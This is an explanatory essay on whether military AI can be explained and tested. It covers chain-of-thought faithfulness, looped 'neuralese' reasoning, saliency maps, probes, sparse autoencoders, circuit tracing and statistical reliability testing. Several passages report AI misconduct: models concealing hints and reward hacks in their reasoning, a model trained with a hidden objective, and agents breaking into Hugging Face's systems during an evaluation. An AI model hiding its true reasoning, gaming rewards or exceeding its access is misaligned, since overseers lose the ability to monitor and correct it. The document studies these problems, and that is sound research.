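Unlike the recogniser, a language model can write out reasons for its answers, but those reasons may be inaccurate. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When developers train a model to write a chain of thought before its answer, that text holds intermediate results. The weights still produce every token in the chain, by the same kind of arithmetic that scores a photograph. Training mostly rewards a correct final answer, which a model can give without accurately describing how it got there.

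A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways it can fail to do so:

- The computation may settle the answer first, and the text then supplies a plausible justification for it.
- The model may need the extra steps that writing gives it, even though the words don't describe what happens in those steps.
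- The choice or order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss.

The most obvious danger at a headquarters is that a model's explanation leaves out the real reason for its recommendation. Suppose a staff officer asks a model to compare two routes and mentions that the commander prefers the northern one. The model recommends the northern route and writes three paragraphs about bridges and cover. Those paragraphs may all be true, even though the model would have recommended the southern route if the officer hadn't mentioned the commander's preference.

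In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer indicated by a planted clue. The models learned to use the clue more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

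These models date from early 2025 and could answer many of the questions without writing anything down. A chain of thought may be more faithful when a problem is too hard to solve without one. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful chains on ordinary test questions without hints. One sign is that a model answers "yes" both when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer and when asked whether the second is, and defends both answers. Models trained to reason did better than others but were still sometimes unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were also substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison covered only one type of hint and one set of questions.

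The most detailed measurements of 2026 concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability, a more practical quality than faithfulness, is the extent to which someone reading the chain can infer what the model did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how well a second model, the monitor, could answer questions about Astra's behaviour on a task. In some tests the monitor had to detect whether a hint had changed Astra's answer, and in others it had to identify which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem. OpenAI ran the tests with the monitor reading only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. When it read only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most chain lengths.

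Most of the difference arose because Astra's chains were shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty, so they lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, but not in every case. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain gave a seemingly unrelated reason, which is the same problem as in the staff officer's case. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often, though OpenAI attributes some of the improvement to faults in the tests.

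OpenAI also measured how far a model can shape its chain of thought when a user tells it to, for instance by writing only in lower case. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the user asked a trivia question and told the model to think about something else. Astra's chain described sunlight on a wooden desk, but its answer was still correct. The example shows that a chain of thought can be unrelated to the computation behind an answer. It doesn't show that Astra writes unrelated chains of thought unasked, and OpenAI found no sign that the model can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

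Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models but that its chains of thought remain legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it tests its models, though less in the more powerful ones. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank the models from these results.

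Developers could restore some legibility by having models write more, though this takes more time and computing. Punishing a model for suspicious content in its chain of thought is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that this can lead the model to conceal an intention without changing its behaviour. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. It also found that the model's control over its chain of thought rose along with its ability to do tasks without one. If the two keep rising together, written reasons may become less informative as models improve, without anyone intending it.

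### Reasoning without text

Every language model does some of its work between one token and the next, without writing it down. To produce each token, the model passes its input through a series of layers, perhaps a hundred of them. If a problem needs more steps than the model has layers, the model must write intermediate steps in a scratchpad, where people can read them. Developers can get around this limit by sending intermediate results back through some of the layers before the model writes anything.

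*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an explanatory essay, illustrates such a "looped" model with four layers. The data go through layers 1, 2 and 3, then repeat layers 2 and 3 twice before reaching layer 4, so four layers perform eight steps of processing. The data sent round the loop are a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers nickname "neuralese". This design has considerable commercial appeal because, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

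At least one leading model appears to use loops to a limited extent. Kahn reports that OpenAI built part of Astra this way, which The Information reported first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had restricted the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra still writes chains of thought. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, and that nobody has confirmed that any leading model works entirely without written reasoning.

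People disagree about whether a few loops matter. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, thinks much of the alarm is hype. He points to Nanbeige, a small model that runs its stack of 22 layers twice and so behaves roughly like a model with 44, a depth nobody objects to. Pachocki defended Astra similarly, putting its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On this view, the relevant quantity is the number of silent steps between tokens, however the developer arranges them.

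That seems right as a description of Astra, but it doesn't answer the critics' main worry, which is about precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Adding loops is easier than adding layers because it needs no new weights. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives two reasons why developers haven't kept adding loops: each loop uses computing power that could generate more written tokens, and models learn to reason in words partly by training on human writing, which contains no examples of reasoning in neuralese. These limits on computing power and training technique could weaken. Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", which fits the finding that Astra needs less text.

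A developer can undo this kind of opacity by limiting how many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them down. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see enough of a model's design to verify that it still depends on its written reasoning. In weapons work, losing readable reasoning would mainly affect planning, intelligence and engineering, where armies might use language models. It would not affect the vision model on a drone, which has never reasoned in text.

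### Many systems at once

A strike may depend on several programs, each of which works as its makers intended. Suppose a drone's recognition program gives a blurred shape a 0.6 probability of being a missile launcher. A second program receives the sighting from the drone, from an intelligence database that copied the drone's report, and from a language model's summary of the database. It treats these as three independent sightings. Starting from even odds, it multiplies by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) for each one and gets odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.77. If the alarm threshold is 0.75, the shape becomes a target on the evidence of one blurred picture.

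An investigator who examined each program separately would find no error in any of them. Boothby asks whether linked systems like these become impossible to explain as a whole, even when each part can be explained, and whether that would make the whole legally unacceptable. He leaves the question open. Kwik and Van Engers note that the problem may start in a program that seems unrelated to targeting. Software that positions the vehicle or estimates its fuel can determine what information the targeting software receives, so they want reviewers to examine such programs together.

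Good records would remove much of the difficulty. If every report carried a note of the original picture, the second program could count the sighting once, and an investigator could trace it back to that picture. Records also helped after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Joint behaviour on that scale can therefore be traced if the parts leave legible records. A network of models that exchanged only lists of numbers would be much harder to investigate, and a crew under attack doesn't have time to read even a complete record.

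### Secrecy

Companies and governments also withhold reasoning that someone could otherwise read. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models show users only a summary of the chain of thought. Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. An officer who reads a summary may miss part of the chain, and the chain itself may not accurately reflect the model's computation. Developers withhold raw chains because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because the chains sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits.

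Military secrecy adds to this opacity. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, treats it as a second black box around the first in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) summarises the book's subject as the problems that arise when government secrecy combines with AI opacity. If a strike kills a family in a car, the operator may not know why the recogniser flagged the car, and the relatives, the press and perhaps a court may not learn that a recogniser was involved. Each kind of opacity makes the other harder to challenge. Outsiders can't find a shortcut in a model they aren't allowed to test, and officials who don't understand the model can disclose little about why it flagged a target.

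People could end this kind of opacity without any advance in research by deciding to share information, and they can share it selectively. Davies and Bearman cite a pilot assessment in which AI companies gave METR access to internal models and raw chains of thought under agreed terms. A government could similarly clear independent inspectors to examine a weapon's software, data and test results. The inspectors still couldn't read the software's millions of weights, which nobody can, but they could run their own tests, including one with tanks on tarmac.

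Secrecy is also a problem for people who think measured performance is enough without an account of the model's reasoning, because armies often classify the measurements too. The US Air Force, for example, declined to say how often its AI pilot had beaten a human one, so outsiders could not judge the system by its reasoning or its record.

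## Methods for reading a machine's reasoning

Inspectors could use several methods to put parts of the calculation made by the road recogniser that really detects mud into a form a person can check.

### Heat maps

To make a heat map, an inspector needs a picture, the trained model and one of its outputs, such as the score for "military vehicle". The method gives each pixel a number for its influence on that output, and software colours the picture by these numbers. The inspector can then see whether a high score came from the vehicle or from the ground around it.

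The simplest version measures the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. In the simplified mud detector, the gradient of the sum z consists of the two weights, 2.94 for the background and 1.39 for the shape, so the map would colour the background about twice as strongly as the vehicle. In a real network the gradient differs from picture to picture, so a map for one alarm may not apply to the next.

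A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map after each layer. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

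A useful map should change a great deal in both tests. Maps made with plain gradients did, as did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map after the researchers had randomised the weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An inspector who relied on it might see a neat outline of a tank even if the recogniser had learned to detect mud instead, or had learned nothing. The tests also have limits. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the results depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

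Even a saliency map that passes its tests shows only which pixels influenced the result. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) shows a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A bright patch over a turret therefore doesn't prove that the recogniser treated it as a turret.

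### Heat maps of military vehicles

Researchers have used these methods on systems that recognise military vehicles, mostly with MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten vehicle types. Modern networks identify about 99% of its test pictures correctly. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) reviews two decades of evidence that part of that accuracy comes from the ground around the vehicle. For example, Heiligers and Huizing made Grad-CAM maps for a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten types. When Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from a trained network's input pictures, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead cut accuracy to 27%.

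In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much the ground around a target affects a model's score when it classifies radar images. The method adds the regions of an image in every possible order and averages how much each region changes the score. They traced the model's reliance on the ground to similar ground textures in the training and test images.

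Radar maps also take expertise to read. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) points out that shadows and spots of interference influence recognition too. A shadow's shape depends on the vehicle that casts it, so an inspector would be wrong to treat every bright patch outside the hull as a fault.

Shaya's own check, cruder than a heat map but arguably more informative, was to black out the middle of each MSTAR picture, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and train a network on the frames. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% by guessing. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy without the vehicle was 63.3%, against 2.5% by guessing.

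Those networks were trained only on the ground, so their scores show that the vehicle can be identified from the ground, not that an ordinary network uses it. Shaya's test on new scenes is better evidence that ordinary networks do. A network trained on whole pictures scored 22.8% there, while one trained on the vehicles alone scored 30.8%, so the ground had misled the first. Shaya also tested a model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It did no better than the ordinary network on whole MSTAR pictures but was about six points better at guessing the vehicle from the ground. A buyer comparing normal test scores would not see that difference. All these studies used public pictures, and none tested software from a fielded weapon.

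### Probes

A probe tests whether a model's internal activity contains information about a concept that the inspector chooses, such as a red cross. The inspector runs pictures with and without red crosses through the recogniser and records the numbers at one of its middle layers. The inspector then trains a simple classifier to sort the pictures into the two groups using only those numbers. If the classifier fails on new pictures, the recogniser may not register this ambulance marking at that layer, which would be a good reason to test the recogniser on ambulances.

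A probe's success is harder to interpret, because the recogniser may not use the concept that the probe detects. Suppose the layer holds two numbers, a and b. In pictures with a red cross a is 0.9, and in pictures without one it is 0.1, while b doesn't depend on the cross. If the next layer computes z = 0 × a + 2 × b, the probe would detect red crosses perfectly, but they would have no effect on the recogniser's score. A method called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors, measures this effect. It finds the direction in which the layer's numbers move when the concept appears, then measures how much a small move in that direction changes the score, which in this example would be zero.

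Someone still has to think of the concept to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when nobody does. They planted shortcuts in training pictures, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of one age group, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They kept only the models that had clearly learned the shortcut, meaning that adding it to a picture switched the output to the linked class more than 85% of the time.

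When the researchers knew what the shortcut was, heat maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were worse at detecting the blur. None of the methods reliably separated a faulty model from a sound one when the researchers had only pictures without the shortcut. Heat maps also falsely indicated shortcuts in models that didn't use them.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw heat maps, some TCAV results, and some the training pictures that had most influenced the output, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned about the shortcut. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only with visible shortcuts. For the road recogniser, this suggests that inspectors who already suspect mud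 could confirm it, but others might dismiss a bright patch of ground as noise.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the method, recommends it for discovering unknowns. It is a second network that researchers train on the internal numbers of the first. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a recogniser that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy:

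1. Sharma ran the photographs through the recogniser and recorded the numbers near its end, where it divides each picture into 49 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers.
2. The autoencoder learned to convert those 768 numbers into 8,192 new ones, called features, and then to rebuild the original 768 from them.
3. Its training objective was the average squared error of the rebuilt numbers plus 0.01 times the average size of the features. The second term pushes most features to zero, so that only a few are active for any patch.
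4. Sharma took the features with the strongest responses and looked at the 50 patches that activated each of them most, to see what the patches had in common.
5. To test whether a feature mattered, Sharma set it to zero, rebuilt the 768 numbers and let the recogniser finish its calculation, then compared the effect with that of switching off a random feature. Sharma also blurred the matching part of the photograph.

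Some features corresponded to recognisable parts, such as airliner windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed, including one that responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on Boeing 737s. An inspector who named it "landing gear" would wrongly expect it to respond to landing gear on other aircraft.

Sharma concludes that the features are partly interpretable and relevant to the recogniser's output, but that the evidence for an output is often spread over several features and parts of the picture. These results are encouraging but limited. Sharma chose the eight features for the switching-off tests partly because they were easy to interpret, and tested them only where they were most active. The photographs came from a public collection, not a military system.

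Step 5 would be especially useful on the mud detector. An inspector who found a feature active on muddy ground could set it to zero and see how the scores changed. In the simplified version, the score of a civilian car on mud would fall from 0.83 to 0.20, and that of a tank on mud from 0.99 to 0.80. This would show that the mud had caused the false alarm and that the recogniser could still tell a tank from a car without the mud feature.

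Naming thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers have language models do it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) describes a method in which the language model reads examples that activate a feature, writes a description, and predicts which new examples will activate it. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. This score measures when the feature is active but not what it does, so a feature could score perfectly even if switching it off changed nothing. For this reason, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations that researchers can test by controlled experiment.

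Sparse autoencoders may also be the wrong choice for someone who knows what to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful requests to a language model, and it moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing connects features into a diagram of how a language model reached one answer. Researchers first train a replacement built from sparse features for parts of the model. They run a single prompt through it, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and delete the weak links. They then test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

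Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published such diagrams in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Texas linked "Dallas" to the answer, "Austin". The model answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California ones.

Another of their examples resembles the staff officer whose model recommends the route that the commander prefers. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sum that included a cosine it couldn't calculate, and told it the user's answer. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the diagram showed that it had chosen an intermediate value by working backwards from that answer. Circuit tracing can therefore sometimes catch an unfaithful chain of thought. A headquarters could use it to check whether the commander's preference had influenced a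 recommendation.

The diagrams are incomplete, however. They describe the replacement model, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and they leave out what determines which earlier words the model draws on. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A planner's prompt could run to many pages, so the success rate for such prompts might well be lower.

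### Searching for a planted objective

A harder test is whether people can find a problem that someone else has hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden problem. Developers often train models with a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and reward models make systematic errors. The researchers taught the language model about a list of these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It began to exploit others on the list too, which suggested that it had learned a general objective to get high scores from reward models. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it.

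Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, probing conversations with the model, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that outsiders can find a hidden objective if they have enough access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because the training data contained documents describing the reward models' errors, and teams with the data could search for them. Only the fourth team had restricted access, so nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to the restriction. But an army that buys a planning model and can only send it prompts has the same limited access, so it would be sensible to ask for the weights and training data in the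 contract.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She argues in part that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. Even when it agrees, it may rely on different factors. For example, a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record can have outputs that correlate with race, so an explanation could reproduce those outputs using race, which the model never used.

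She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a learned model with three rules is about as accurate on data from one Florida county. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

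Software finds such rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if the rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. A weapons maintenance unit could use the same method to predict which engines will fail, and its mechanics could check each rule against what they know.

Readability can also improve accuracy, because people can see mistakes in the data and fix them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and reprocessing the data produced much larger gains.

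The main reply to Rudin comes from Kwik and Van Engers, who point out that militaries want AI for hard tasks. People often can't state the rules for something they know how to do, such as riding a bicycle, and it is then easier to train a machine with examples. Designers also turn to machine learning when they can't anticipate every situation or every change an enemy might make. These reasons apply more on land, among buildings, vegetation and civilians, than in open air or at sea. Yet Kwik and Van Engers don't dismiss readability, because if one vehicle fails and many others run the same software, an army needs to find the cause before the rest fail too.

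The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, whereas a photograph has only brightness values. She accepts that opaque models have major advantages in image recognition, but thinks designers can build in some readability without losing accuracy. One way is a concept bottleneck, in which a network first identifies concepts that people have chosen, such as tracks, a gun barrel or a red cross, and a simpler model then uses them to classify the vehicle. An operator could correct a wrong concept and see the classification change, although the network that identifies the concepts would still be opaque.

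Kwik and Van Engers therefore have the better argument about software that interprets a drone's camera images, while Rudin has the better argument about software that ranks reports or predicts breakdowns from tidy records. Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require developers to report how accurate a readable model would be. An army could adopt the milder proposal immediately and learn over time how much accuracy it would lose by using readable models.

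Readable models can mislead too. A rule may reflect a coincidence in the data, and users may misunderstand what it covers, as the Patriot crew seem to have done with their radar symbol.

### What DARPA tested on users

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The programme concentrated on two military problems, analysing intelligence and operating autonomous systems, according to DARPA's page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Its call for proposals included a graph on which accuracy fell as explainability rose. Rudin objected that the graph was not based on data. Turek labels a similar graph "notional" in DARPA's later slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

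The programme's studies involved about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. One team also used an explanation method to check whether an image recogniser was relying on the right parts of a picture, and raised its accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

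In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues had 124 people watch an AI-controlled tank choose which of four areas to attack in a simple game. Each person saw heat maps, bars showing the rewards the AI expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both gave significantly better accounts of how the AI worked than those who saw neither. Every group was inconsistent at predicting the AI's next move.

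The team then tested a procedure based on the US Army's after-action review. Participants predicted what the AI would do, watched what it did, and wrote down why. Given the same explanations, people who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for those who didn't, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real flaws. The participants were experienced strategy game players, not soldiers, but the result suggests that explanations are much more useful to people who have a method for using them.

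Another team in the programme was more pessimistic. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain, and that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI that were hard to correct. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, warns that users may think an explainable system is less likely to make mistakes. Sweden, India and the United Kingdom have also taken an interest in explainable military AI, but Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, found no published measures of their progress.

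A tester can spend weeks applying these methods to a recogniser, while an operator may have only seconds. An investigator has time but needs the exact version of the model and a record of its input.

| Method | Tester: what could make it fail? | Operator: should I accept this output? | Investigator: why did it produce this output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Suggests which parts of a picture to change in the next test | May reveal that an alarm came from the ground, if there is time to look | Locates the influential pixels but not how the model used them |
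| Probe | Checks for a concept that the tester already has in mind | Could set off a warning when the model registers a red cross | Shows that information was present, not that it affected the output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Can turn up features that nobody suspected | Too slow to interpret during an attack | Can test a suspected cause by switching a feature off |
| Circuit tracing | Can show whether a language model relies on hints in sample prompts | Too slow and incomplete for routine use | Can reconstruct some of the steps behind one answer |
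| Readable model | Lets the tester check every rule | Shows which facts the rules leave out | Allows an exact rerun of the rules on the recorded input |

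## Whether testing can replace understanding

An army could skip all of these methods and judge a recogniser by its test record alone. The best argument for doing so compares AI with weapons already in service. Nobody expects a naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile strike to understand the missile's guidance algorithm. The officer has to know how accurate the missile is, where it works, how it tends to fail and which rules govern its use, and is accountable for launching it with that knowledge. On this view, AI only needs to be legible statistically. Testers should measure its performance thoroughly and publish the results, so that officers know what they are choosing to use.

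Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that having a human approve each attack offers little protection if that person can't understand what the AI is calculating. Supporters of testing can agree, and they welcome interpretability research, but they regard any account of a model's reasons as a hypothesis, whereas testers can count its errors.

They would also split a targeting system into small parts and test each one. One model might estimate civilian harm, another might check a strike against the rules of engagement, and a third might flag outdated reference data, which a preliminary US investigation found had led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Each part would have to do better than the people who do that job now, in the conditions where the army means to use it and while testers try to make it fail.

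This is a demanding standard, and armies probably seldom hold their human analysts to anything like it. But the comparison with the missile is weak because the engineers who wrote the guidance algorithm understand it, even if the officer doesn't, and can work out where it will fail without firing a missile there. There may be nobody who understands a learned recogniser that well, so people have only the test record to judge where it will fail.

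Good test results for the parts also don't guarantee that the whole system will work well. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a module or a system may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations. The three programs that together identified one blurred picture as a missile launcher could each have passed a separate test.

### How many trials a claim needs

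Suppose a recogniser gets through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record is. By convention, testers look for the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

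When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, an army therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in all.

Tests in these numbers are manageable for a recogniser, because pictures are easy to obtain, but they are much harder to carry out with live weapons. Thirty firings without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

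The trials also have to be independent, so video frames of the same lorry don't count as separate trials. If engineers retrain the model, the army has to start counting again unless it has reason to think the old results still apply. If the model changes every few weeks, the army might never build up a long test record.

### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software for which even one failure in 1,000 is far too many. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where engineers wanted aircraft controls with a failure probability as low as one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

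Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers working on the same task may make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than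 independence would predict. Testers also could not show that very reliable versions fail independently, because a shared failure might be so rare that a century of testing would probably miss it.

Few weapons have to meet a standard like this. Armies accept that some missiles miss, and they can learn a great deal about a recogniser from 3,000 trials. Butler and Finelli's argument applies mainly where a single failure would be catastrophic. They mention software that arms nuclear warheads, and an air-defence system that could fire on an airliner is another plausible case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that ultra-high reliability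 is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Measured performance is not enough for the most dangerous functions, even if the tests are perfectly realistic. Confidence in these functions has to come partly from reasoning about the design, for example from a proof that the program can't send a certain command. People can reason this way only about a design they can follow.

### Encounters the tests left out

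The 3/n bound assumes that the trials contain the same mix of cases as the war. Suppose the recogniser passes 3,000 trials, so that its failure rate on familiar cases is at most 0.1%. In the war, 2% of encounters are of a kind that the tests never included, and it fails in 30% of those. Its overall failure rate could then be

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 0.7%

This is seven times the bound. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because nearly all the failures come from cases the tests leave out.

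| Trials without a failure | Upper bound from the tests | Failure rate in the war |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.61% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.6% |

If the testers had taken their 3,000 cases from the war itself, about 60 would have been of the unfamiliar kind, and the recogniser would have failed on about 18 of them. But an army usually has to test before the war, with whatever vehicles, places and weather it can arrange.

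If the unfamiliar cases result from weather or terrain, they might stay at 2% of encounters. But an enemy who discovers them will try to create more, because each one saves a vehicle or wastes a munition, and the trick may require only some paint or a different parking place. If half of all encounters become the unfamiliar kind, the failure rate rises to about 15%. Testers would have to anticipate every such trick, because the enemy needs only one that works. Doctors also use medicines on the strength of trials without always knowing how they work, but weapons differ in an important way because an enemy tries to make them fail.

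Knowing which features a model uses can reveal some of these cases in advance. An inspector who knew that the road recogniser relies on mud would test it on tanks on tarmac, since no number of trials at the muddy training area would expose this weakness. If it fails 30% of the time on tarmac, ten trials there have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure, because 0.7^10 is about 0.03.

Testers can also find weaknesses without reading the model. The Marines who got past DARPA's camera system knew nothing about its weights and just tried things. People who think measured performance is enough want this kind of testing, not only 3,000 routine pictures. Reading the model isn't dependable either. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that the methods they tested could not reliably detect a shortcut that nobody suspected. Still, there are far more possible disguises than testers can try, and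 even a rough idea of what the model responds to helps them choose which to try first.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

William Boothby, a retired air commodore, has warned that a system may reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. In June 2026 he asked whether acceptable test results are enough to justify using a system in operations if nobody knows how it reaches its answers.

A wrong reason does no harm as long as it keeps producing right answers. An army that fought only where the engineers had taken their photographs would do better with the mud detector than with the version that used shape. But the army would not know what made those places suitable. Boothby notes that a weapons review covers the circumstances in which a state intends to use a weapon, and that the state needs further legal advice if these change. A cautious army might approve the mud detector only for open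 roads in daylight and dry weather, but whether it works depends on the ground under the vehicles, which none of those limits addresses.

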